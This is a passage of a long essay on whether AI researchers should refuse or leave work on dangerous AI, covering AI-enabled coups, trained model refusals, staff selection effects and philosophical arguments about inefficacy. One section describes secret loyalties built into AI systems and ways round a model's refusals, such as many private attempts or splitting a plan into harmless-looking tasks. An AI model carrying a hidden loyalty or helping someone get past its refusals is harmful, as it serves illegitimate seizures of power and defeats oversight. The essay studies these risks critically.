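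The present arrangement may not last long. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a short trend is risky, but forecasters have recently erred by being too cautious. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

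Refusing to work probably has more effect now than it will in a few years, so a researcher who intends to refuse some day has a reason not to wait. The same applies to mass threats to leave, which work only while the company needs the people who make them.

Those who expect the remaining humans to matter more have in mind the decisions those people will make. If ten people direct the work of a hundred thousand agents, each can stop a great deal of it. But some of that power comes from their position rather than rare skill. A chief scientist can block a training run only while she holds the job, and the company can replace her with someone who will approve it. She is hard to replace only if her judgement is also scarce, for instance because nobody else can tell whether the agents' results are sound. AI may take longer to learn this kind of judgement than to learn coding, though nobody knows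 how much longer.

### The people a coup needs

Automation could also remove a form of refusal that has little to do with the pace of research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power.

1. Anyone who wants to seize power or hold on to it illegally has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and workers.
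2. Those people can refuse, and a leader who expects them to refuse may never try.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. The AI might obey where people would have refused.
5. So a few people could take power in circumstances where they would previously have failed.

The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates the first two steps. Its leaders wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

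The fewer people a plot needs, the fewer chances there are for someone's conscience to stop it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each of them has a 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, and one alarm is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 percent. This calculation is simplified, because real plots can survive some refusals and people's decisions to refuse are not independent. Soldiers, for example, watch what other soldiers do.

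Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce loyal to them alone, so a head of state would no longer need officials' consent. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others use without suspecting it. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computer systems. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

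The third step of the argument is the most uncertain. AI that can plan a coup may be unable to occupy a parliament building, and plotters will need soldiers until robots can do that. Exclusive access also matters, because plotters gain much less from their AI if the police, the courts and rival politicians have equally good AI.

Researchers at a frontier AI company may matter in a way that replaceability arguments overlook. Suppose an executive wants to give a model a secret loyalty and needs twenty engineers to help. He may be able to replace any engineer who refuses, but each refusal leaves one more person who knows about the plan. If AI agents can do the engineering, he may not need to tell anyone.

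### Models that refuse

The fourth step, that AI might obey where people would have refused, depends on how companies train their models. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude, its family of models, to think and behave. In it, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people. It worries that replacing those people with AI would remove a check, and it wants Claude to preserve that check by refusing to help.

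Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help people gain or use power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also gives Claude a short list of things it must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, and one of them is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

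If the training works, this could be a stronger check than human conscience in some respects. Nobody can threaten a model's family or offer it a promotion. A general with a reluctant officer can look for a more willing one, but every copy of the model would refuse.

But copies of a model also fail together, because someone who finds a way around one copy's refusal has probably found a way around them all. A thousand soldiers each decide for themselves, so someone who wants them all to obey has to persuade or frighten many of them. Someone trying to misuse a model can also make thousands of attempts in private, or divide the plan into tasks that each look harmless. People fall for divided tasks too, but soldiers can at least see where they are and talk to each other.

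A model's refusal is also less likely to warn anyone. Officers who reject an order can tell parliament or the newspapers. Anthropic lets Claude act as a "conscientious objector", meaning it may object and decline to take part. But for now Anthropic asks Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't trust Claude's judgement enough. This caution is reasonable, because a model that misreads a situation could make false accusations on a huge scale. But it also means that a plotter whom Claude turns down may be able to try something else without anyone finding out.

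The most serious weakness is that the company that trains a model to refuse can also train it to stop. Anthropic tells Claude to withdraw its help if the company's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic wants this because its training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, and a model with bad values would be dangerous if it resisted correction. So Claude may refuse to help Anthropic's leaders seize power, but it should not stop them from replacing it with a model that will help. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also covers only the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

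A model's trained refusal can replace a soldier's or an official's refusal only as long as nobody who controls the training removes it. Whether anyone removes it depends on the people who can see the training and are willing to object, and a company that automates its research needs fewer such people.

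## Selection: who remains when the most concerned people leave

When people leave a company because they think its work is dangerous, those who stay are on average less worried than the staff were before. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up caused by who joins and who leaves. It supports an argument against refusing dangerous work.

1. The people most likely to refuse or resign are those who take catastrophic risk most seriously.
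2. The company fills their places with people who, on average, take it less seriously.
3. So its staff become less concerned about catastrophic risk.
4. A less concerned staff takes fewer precautions and objects less often.
5. So refusal makes the company's work more dangerous, unless it also slows the work enough to make up for this.

If the replaceability argument is right, refusing achieves nothing. If the selection argument is right, refusing does harm.

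Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the selection argument in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. If everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow slightly, which he would welcome, but he thought the overall result would be bad. He expected the remaining companies to take the investment and much of the talent, and to be run by people who don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. Karnofsky is not neutral, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and he has a large financial stake in the company.

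### How far the mix shifts

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are seriously concerned about catastrophic risk. One hundred of the 300 leave, and the company replaces them from a pool in which 10 percent are concerned. It now has 210 concerned staff, made up of the 200 who stayed and 10 of the newcomers, so their share has fallen from 30 percent to 21 percent.

Even if 30 percent of the newcomers had been concerned, the share of concerned employees would have fallen to 23 percent. To keep it at 30 percent, the company would have had to hire only concerned people.

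The figure of 10 percent is invented, but there is some reason to think the pool is less concerned than the people who leave. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe, and that many skilled machine learning researchers knew little of the field's basic ideas. A company that hires for technical skill alone will presumably get many people like that. But applicants to a company like Anthropic have probably read more about the danger than the average researcher has, and a company can ask about it in interviews.

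In a company that is growing quickly, hiring changes the mix of views among staff far more than resignations do. Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to more than 2,000 by November 2025, according to *Anthropic*, Pasricha's organisation chart for The Information. Suppose that half of the first 300 were seriously concerned, and a tenth of the next 1,700. The concerned share would have dropped from 50 percent to 16 percent with no resignations. If 50 of the original concerned staff had also left, it would have dropped to about 14 percent. So someone who accepts the selection argument should worry more about concerned people who never apply than about the occasional resignation.

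### What a concerned minority can change

Staff don't vote on training runs, so a fall in the share of concerned employees from 30 percent to 21 percent changes no decision directly. The fall matters more in small teams. If concerned people were spread at random, the chance that a team of five had none of them would rise from 17 percent to 31 percent. Nearly twice as many of these teams would have nobody inclined to say that a test result looks wrong. In a team of twenty, the chance would stay below 1 percent.

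Many concerned people choose safety work, so they are concentrated in safety teams. About 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of future, more general AI systems, but only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A former colleague described those who left as "individually giving up". These 14 or so people were a tiny share of OpenAI's employees but nearly half of the group working on the safety of such systems.

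It also matters whether concerned people act differently. An engineer who worries about extinction has no effect on the risk if she writes the same code an unworried replacement would. The selection argument is a reason for her to stay only if she will at some point object, refuse a task or warn somebody, and she could lose her job for doing any of these.

Managers are most likely to listen when a request demands little of the company. Karnofsky's hopes for Anthropic rest largely on its developing safety measures so undemanding that even companies racing to win will adopt them. He compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which a few protesters could win a pledge from a food company because the change was affordable. Demanding requests do worse. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner describes months of trying to change Google's policy on government and military work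 from inside. By his account, a proposal lay neglected until Google signed a contract with the Pentagon, and he then resigned. Turner concluded that "Pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power". His dispute was over weapons and immigration enforcement rather than extinction, but a researcher who wants her employer to give up a training run is asking for at least as great a sacrifice.

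The arithmetic also holds each person's level of concern fixed, but events can change it. OpenAI lost many of its most worried people in 2024. Yet in September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the statement as a sign of growing agreement in the industry.

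### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the fullest defence of joining a frontier AI company. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI, and he puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He defends joining Anthropic, yet he thinks that the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

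He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger, and the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else might build it anyway.

Carlsmith joined to help write Claude's constitution. He concedes that most of the danger probably comes from models that disobey their constitution, and better drafting won't help with those. But he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe by following flawed instructions to the letter, and that good instructions might help prevent people from using AI to seize power. He believes his background suits him unusually well to this work. He also wanted to see how AI development works after years of writing about it from a distance.

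The first objection Carlsmith answers is that Anthropic does more harm than good. He thinks it probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like. A frontier company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility, and he guesses that this outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race. Anthropic published evidence of this kind in June 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), it reported that Claude was writing most of the code merged into the company's codebase and argued that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of this acceleration.

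Carlsmith, though, thinks that whether Anthropic does net harm does not settle whether he should work there, and he explains why in a footnote. Someone who joins an institution will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever it is already doing, so at a harmful institution she should expect to do harm. Her own work may do enough good to outweigh this, but she has to check her particular case and allow for her biases. Even then, taking part might be wrong in itself, or might violate a policy she would want everyone in her position to follow.

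Carlsmith doesn't work through these last two possibilities. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to do safety work where they do. That intuition is enough to support his modest conclusion that the claim "Anthropic is net negative" does not by itself show that nobody should work there. It only weakly supports any stronger conclusion, because the critics doubt the judgement of these people and of those who admire them.

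His other answers are shorter.

- Some people say that anyone worried about AI should campaign from outside to restrain it. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he wants somebody to make progress on safety in the time it would buy, and he thinks insiders can promote restraint too.
- Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make the field reluctant to criticise the company. He accepts that he is making this worse.
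- A job there might limit what he can say. He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only his writing about his work for the company, and he would treat a failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave.
- Colleagues and money might distort his views. He had already published his main opinions, planned to keep talking to outsiders and meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit.
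- His presence might make the public trust Anthropic too much. He therefore listed disagreements, such as being more worried about misalignment than the typical employee and probably wanting to push harder for regulation.

Readers pressed him on where he would draw the line and on why he would take equity in the company at all, when his work might one day give him reason to oppose a profitable model. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he couldn't casually turn down so much money, which he wanted partly for donations and partly for his own security and family. He said he would accept the equity for now and reconsider later.

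Carlsmith wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and another reader asked what conditions would justify that. Karnofsky, when asked a similar question, said that clear signs of malice in a very powerful model would be enough for him. In uncertain cases, he would want to know what a pause could accomplish. An employee who takes that position can nearly always find a reason to continue, because the first cases will be uncertain.

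Few people can use Carlsmith's argument, because it depends on a specific job that he thinks he can do better than others, and that job is not capabilities work. An engineer who speeds up training would need a different defence.

### Whether joining changes the joiner

The selection argument assumes that concerned people who stay will remain concerned. Remmelt Ellen denies this in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He argues that working long hours among people on similar salaries harms researchers' judgement, and that managers can move them to work they never signed up for. He also thinks that safety methods often make models easier to sell, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians.

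Ellen offers little evidence for the claim about judgement. His example is a safety researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem but never got back to him, which may show only that the researcher was busy.

One reader answered him with the selection argument and would even encourage worried people to take capabilities jobs. Capabilities staff see projects that safety staff may not, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss an engineer's concerns than those of someone whose job is to raise them.

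Ellen replied that this treats the choice as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, he argued, a whole community would withdraw its approval of the companies. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. 80,000 Hours disagreed and said that working at a frontier company, even in a non-safety role, could be the best step for some of its readers.

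Ellen's reply exposes a weakness in the case for staying. If each of the 300 concerned employees in the earlier example reasons that her own departure would only make the company worse, all 300 stay, even when they could have forced a change by leaving together. An AI-generated review that a reader posted under Carlsmith's essay similarly criticized him for not exploring how worried researchers might all arrive at the same justification. According to The Next Web, Coxon said researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic carry on for a similar reason, the belief that a competitor would move faster.

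Carlsmith and Karnofsky both answer that some competitors will race whatever anyone else does, so a safety-minded company can't stop them by setting an example. That is a good reply to the demand that Anthropic shut down alone. It is a weaker reply to an employee, because the people whose choices resemble hers are worried employees at her own company and its rivals, not the executives who want to race.

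An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities came close to accepting this in a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*. The employee thought a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the present course, though a controlled slowdown would be better still. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence, but they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs shared their views and would reason the same way. Nolan counted more than 1,300 signatures from staff of frontier AI companies on the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than quitting, but the number suggests that more people at these companies share worried employees' concerns than many of those employees had assumed.

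The evidence on whether insiders' views shift is thin. Carlsmith is a rare case of someone who published detailed opinions both before and after joining. In March 2026, about four months into the job, he still supported strong restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wanted to outlaw AI development that might endanger everyone until a neutral third party had certified its safety, with a case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. But four months is a short time, and someone who has already published his opinions is probably less likely than most to abandon them.

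Other evidence suggests the opposite. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In a second-hand account, a researcher decided after much thought that their alignment work at OpenAI was good, but a few months after quitting, they were aghast at the concerns they had dismissed while there.

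If current employees were less worried than outsiders, the job might have changed their minds, or the more worried employees might have left. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined, during their employment and after they left.

Such a survey should ask people both how likely they think extinction is and whether they think their own work makes it less likely. Hubinger and Carlsmith both give high estimates of the risk while working at Anthropic, so a salary evidently doesn't prevent people from holding or stating them. But an employee who believes that AI may kill everyone can remain quite comfortable in her job if she believes her work reduces that risk. Money and friendships at work would influence this second belief most, and it is much harder for an outsider to check.

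### How leaving OpenAI created Anthropic

Concerned people who leave a company may also start another. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. All seven co-founders of Anthropic left OpenAI that year, according to Pasricha. They included the vice president who oversaw safety and policy and the head of the team studying what happens inside models. OpenAI therefore lost several of the people best placed to object to its later decisions.

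Conscience was only part of the reason Amodei left OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* describes disagreements over safety alongside quarrels about recognition, influence and access to meetings. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and never had to work with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, again. OpenAI rejected both conditions.

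Amodei later said that the founders had no idea how Anthropic would make money. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that by December 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion and many large businesses preferred its models to OpenAI's.

Employees who leave to start a new company affect the field differently from those who leave it altogether. Suppose that the 100 concerned employees in the earlier example found a company instead of retiring. The concerned share of their old employer's staff still falls to 21 percent, but the two companies together have 310 concerned people among 1,100, or 28 percent. The concerned share of the field has hardly fallen, but the field has gained 100 workers and another competitor.

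A commenter on *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, about the company OpenAI's former chief scientist founded in 2024, described a "disturbing pattern" in which an unhappy engineer leaves to start a safer company and market pressure then turns it into another entrant in the race. Carlsmith, who prefers the world with Anthropic to one without it, says that this comparison requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some might still be at OpenAI, arguing for caution, and others might be helping it build models faster.

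Anthropic's history also casts doubt on the idea that a concerned staff makes a company cautious. Nearly everyone there at the start had chosen a company that presented safety as its purpose. Carlsmith notes that some early investors apparently understood Anthropic to be committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it now pushes that frontier. He believes that the early reluctance was sincere and that Anthropic made real sacrifices to hold back for a time before giving up.

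## Inefficacy and overdetermination: contributions that seem to make no difference

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic because he thought his contribution would matter. Most people at a large AI company have less reason to think theirs will. An engineer may accept that her company's next model could cause a catastrophe, but point out that her work is a few hundred lines of code among millions. Philosophers call this the problem of inefficacy, in which one person's contribution to a collective harm seems to make no difference.

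There are four different reasons why it might seem so.

- The contribution may be too small to notice. One factory's smoke might add a single molecule of poison to the air that each person breathes.
- It may matter only at a threshold. One vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes are evenly split.
- Other people may already contribute more than enough. If five people push a car that four could move, any one of them could stop. This is overdetermination.
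- Someone else may be waiting to supply it. This is replaceability, which differs from overdetermination because the other person contributes only if the first one doesn't.

### Glover's bandits

The modern discussion began with Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, but correctly says that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover notes that this argument could excuse almost anything, even contract killing, since somebody else can always be found to do it. Yet he thinks the argument is hard to answer for people who judge actions by their consequences, as he does.

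He starts with contributions that make a very small difference. Some look small only compared with the size of the problem. Someone who saves one person from a famine has done something important, however many others she couldn't reach.

Other contributions really are tiny, and for these Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a sharp boundary, like the one between winning and losing an election. A vote that doesn't carry a candidate across it has no effect on who wins. A discrimination threshold is only the point at which people begin to notice a harm that grows by degrees. During a power shortage, one household's electric heater might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, even though nobody would notice.

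Glover defends this distinction with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. A week later the bandits want to do it again, but they now have moral doubts. One of them proposes that each bandit take one bean from every bowl, since each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can tell when a single bean is missing. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

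Glover proposes the principle of divisibility to avoid agreeing with the bandits. Under this principle, if a harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable amount of it, then I have caused a hundredth of that amount. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches, which is as bad as taking one whole lunch.

The principle doesn't apply to absolute thresholds, so it doesn't assign a voter any share of the blame for an election result that would have been the same without her vote. Glover is also inclined to think that someone who runs a heater while everyone else saves electricity does no harm, because her use doesn't combine with other people's to cause a noticeable loss. The harm an act does can therefore depend on what other people do.

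None of this answers the weapons scientist, whose replacement would do the same work. Glover, like 80,000 Hours, tells him to consider the side effects of taking the job, including its influence on his colleagues. Glover adds that a scientist who refuses the job can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. One who takes it and secretly works slowly may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

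Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which each person's choice influences other people's. A small party that wins a few more votes looks more electable, and so attracts more votes next time. Scientists' refusals to take a job might spread in the same way. But Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still have good reason to take it.

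Some people would tell the scientist to refuse regardless. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but objects that their refusal to take part in wrongdoing may leave others worse off.

### Parfit's moral mathematics

Derek Parfit developed Glover's examples in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The mistakes are crediting each person with an equal share of what a group does, considering only the effects of single acts, and ignoring small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects.

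To argue against equal shares, Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift, and four are already going. If I join them, my equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, but I could instead save ten other people elsewhere by myself. If I decide by counting shares, I join the rescue, and those ten people die even though the miners would have been saved without me. An engineer who divides the deaths from a possible catastrophe by the number of people at her company makes the same mistake. Glover's principle avoids this objection because it covers only harms that come in degrees, and the lift either rises or it doesn't.

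Parfit's next example is a case of overdetermination. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. Parfit says an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit considers engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If a nuclear reactor has many components, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every day of causing a catastrophe, these engineers will cause one fairly soon. He concludes that small chances matter when they threaten very many people or when people take them very many times.

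His best-known example concerns imperceptible effects. In what he calls the bad old days, each of a thousand torturers had his own victim and turned a switch a thousand times. The victim couldn't feel any single turn but ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

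Parfit gives two explanations of why these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. If pain can get worse by less than a person can notice, each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny increases, which add up to as much suffering as he used to cause. If it can't, each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering. Parfit believed that pain could worsen imperceptibly, but he preferred the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

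The philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes Parfit's appeal to group harm in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. She points out that a torturer could ask why he belongs to the group that does the harm if the harm would be just as bad without him. Parfit had tried to define the group as the smallest number of people who could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. This works for the two shooters. But if five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by stepping off, so there is no single smallest group. Nefsky reports that Parfit later conceded that his definitions excluded the acts he wanted them to include.

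### Kagan's expected-value argument

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we don't need to appeal to groups. In his main example, a butcher sells factory-farmed chickens and orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. If he sells 67 in a day, he orders two crates, just as he would have if he had sold 66, so none of that day's customers made a difference. But if he sells exactly 75, every customer made a difference, because with one sale fewer he would have ordered two crates instead of three.

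A customer who has no idea how many chickens the butcher will sell has a 1 in 25 chance of shopping on a day when her purchase matters. If it does, 25 more chickens suffer. The expected effect, which is the size of the effect multiplied by its probability, is therefore one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter. If the butcher orders *T* chickens for every *T* he sells, the expected effect is

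(1/*T*) × *T* = 1

Kagan allows one exception. If the customer somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, she knows that her purchase changes nothing, so this argument gives her no reason to refrain.

Kagan then argues that the harmless torturers are also a threshold case. Suppose we ask the victim at each setting of the machine whether he is in pain. With the current off he says no, and at the thousandth setting he says yes. If no setting felt different from the one before, he would have to give the same answer at every setting. So at least one turn of the switch changes how he feels, and any one of the torturers may be responsible for it.

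Nefsky objected that this dismisses the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how a heap can stop being a heap when grains are removed one at a time. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that the relevant question is exactly how painful each setting is, not which setting first deserves the vague word "painful". If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which is false. Some settings must therefore be worse than their neighbours, even if the victim can't tell which. Hedden's reply seems logically right to me, but it doesn't establish how likely a torturer is to make things worse.

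### How far away the threshold is

Kagan's customer knows nothing about where the threshold lies. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real people usually know something about it, and that this knowledge can defeat Kagan's argument. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Each sale has almost no expected effect on how many shirts Richard prints, because there is hardly any chance that he will sell exactly 18,001, whereas Kagan's reasoning implies an expected effect of about one more shirt per sale.

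Budolfson thinks that in many markets, shops and wholesalers have buffers, such as selling old meat for dog food, which absorb a small change in demand before it reaches the farm. The chance of making a difference then depends less on how many people take part than on how far their total demand is from the nearest threshold.

Hedden answers that knowing buffers exist is different from knowing where the thresholds are. Budolfson tells us Richard's sales figures and printing rule, but nobody has such figures for the world's chicken farms, and even experts couldn't say which purchase would lead farmers to raise more birds. Hedden grants that voters are sometimes in Richard's position, because polls can show that an election isn't close.

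### A project that needs 1,000 people

A calculation shows how much depends on what a person knows. Suppose a harmful project goes ahead only if at least 1,000 people join. One person is deciding whether to join, and so are 2,000 others. Her choice is decisive only if exactly 999 of the others join. If each of them joins independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

C(2000, 999) × *p*^999 × (1 − *p*)^1001

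where C(2000, 999) is the number of ways to choose 999 people from 2,000. The table also gives the expected number of deaths from her joining if the project would kill a million people.

| What she believes about the others | Chance that she is decisive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each joins with probability 0.5 | 1.8 percent | 17,800 |
| Each joins with probability 0.45 | about 1 in a million | about 1 |
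| Each joins with probability 0.9 | practically zero | practically none |
| Every joining rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 in 2,001 | 500 |
| Every joining rate from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely | about 1 in 400 | 2,500 |

If each of the others has a 0.5 probability of joining, about 1,000 will join, give or take a few dozen, so a total of 999 is relatively likely. At 0.9, about 1,800 will join, and a total anywhere near 999 is almost impossible. If every joining rate is equally likely, so is every total from 0 to 2,000. Only a total of 999 makes her decisive, so her chance of being decisive is 1 in 2,001.

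If the million deaths were divided equally among the 1,000 people the project needs, each person's share would be 1,000. That figure is far too low if the probability is 0.5 and far too high if it is 0.9, which supports Parfit's warning about shares.

The rows with a single fixed probability assume that she knows that probability exactly and that people decide independently. In practice, people read the same news and talk to each other, so a scandal or a pay rise can change hundreds of decisions at once, which makes the total much harder to predict. Uncertainty about the threshold has a similar effect. If she is sure that 1,800 others will join but thinks the project is equally likely to need any number of people from 1 to 2,001, her chance of being decisive is again 1 in 2,001.

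If 1,800 people join a project that needs 1,000, the harm is overdetermined. None of them could stop the project alone, but any 801 could stop it by leaving together.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky argues that an act can make progress towards an outcome without deciding it. She therefore rejects the choice between finding a small chance of making a difference and giving up on consequences. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, James Fanciullo identifies the assumption she denies, that an act which makes no difference must be superfluous.

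Nefsky's version of another of Parfit's examples has 10,000 people each pouring a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to feel. But the men will go on suffering if too few people pour, so each pint helps. Once the cart is full, another pint just spills and doesn't help. Roughly, on her view, an act can help bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way.

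By the same reasoning, an engineer helps to build a dangerous model if the project might still fail for lack of engineers. This is a natural description of what she does, but it is less clear why her help should matter to the victims if they would be just as badly off without it.

### A dangerous model that arrives a day earlier

Suppose a model that could kill everyone arrives one day earlier because of a researcher's work, even after allowing for anyone who would have replaced her. If a replacement would instead have finished on the same day, she has brought nothing forward, and only the side effects Glover describes are left to count.

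A researcher's day of work may add a tiny amount to the probability of extinction. That day may seem as trivial as one stolen bean in Glover's example, but extinction either happens or it doesn't. Glover's principle, which assigns each contributor a fraction of a divisible harm, therefore doesn't apply directly, and the dispute about imperceptible pain hardly matters here.

The day could matter if other researchers are working on a safeguard. Suppose the model will kill all 8 billion people if it arrives before the safeguard and nobody if it arrives after. Her work is decisive if the safeguard becomes ready during the day she has saved. If she thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be ready on any day from five years before the model to five years after it, the chance of this is about 1 in 3,650, and the expected loss is about 2.2 million lives. If she is confident that the safeguard is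 decades away, the expected loss from the model arriving a day earlier is close to zero.

Budolfson's buffers exist at AI companies too. If training can't start until a shipment of chips arrives in March, it makes no difference whether an engineer finishes her code on the first or second of February. She can find this out by asking what the project is waiting for, but she can't look up how much preparation a dangerous model requires, because nobody has a record of past catastrophes comparable to Richard's sales figures. Hedden's reply therefore works better for AI than for T-shirts, though treating every day as equally likely only expresses ignorance.

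The catastrophe may also be overdetermined. Suppose two companies are a month apart, and either one's model would kill everyone. Stopping the first company would then only postpone the deaths. Parfit's argument about sets of acts implies that people at both companies act wrongly, if we can specify who belongs to the set. But even when extinction is inevitable, bringing it forward by a day would deprive 8 billion people of a day each, or about 22 million years of life in total. By the same arithmetic, delaying a model that turns out to be safe and cures diseases would also lose years of life, so the researcher can't consider only the danger.

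Kagan's cancellation fails for a single catastrophe. When the butcher orders in larger crates, the larger order makes up for each customer's lower chance of triggering it. But extinction doesn't get larger when more people contribute to it. If every joining rate is equally likely, joining a project that would kill 8 billion people has an expected toll of about 4 million deaths when there are 2,000 others. With 200,000 others, the toll falls to about 40,000, which is still enormous only because the catastrophe would kill so many people.

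With a single catastrophe, there are also no repeated outcomes to average over. Someone who buys chicken every week for decades will probably trigger an order eventually, but almost every researcher who contributes to a dangerous model will turn out not to have been decisive. Parfit's example of the nuclear engineers is a good answer to people who doubt that an expected loss should guide a one-time gamble. Few of us would let an engineer ignore a small chance of killing millions because the reactor could explode only once.

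Irreversibility makes it harder to learn where the threshold is. A butcher who orders too many chickens can order fewer next week. Researchers who bring forward one powerful model after another without disaster learn that those models did not cross the threshold, but they don't learn how close the next model is to it.

When the stakes are this high, a researcher who doesn't know how close the threshold is has a strong expected-value reason to refuse. She has very little such reason if she has good evidence that her day of work won't affect whether the threshold is reached. Any remaining objection to her taking part must then rest on something other than the difference she makes.

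## Complicity: sharing in a wrong without changing the outcome

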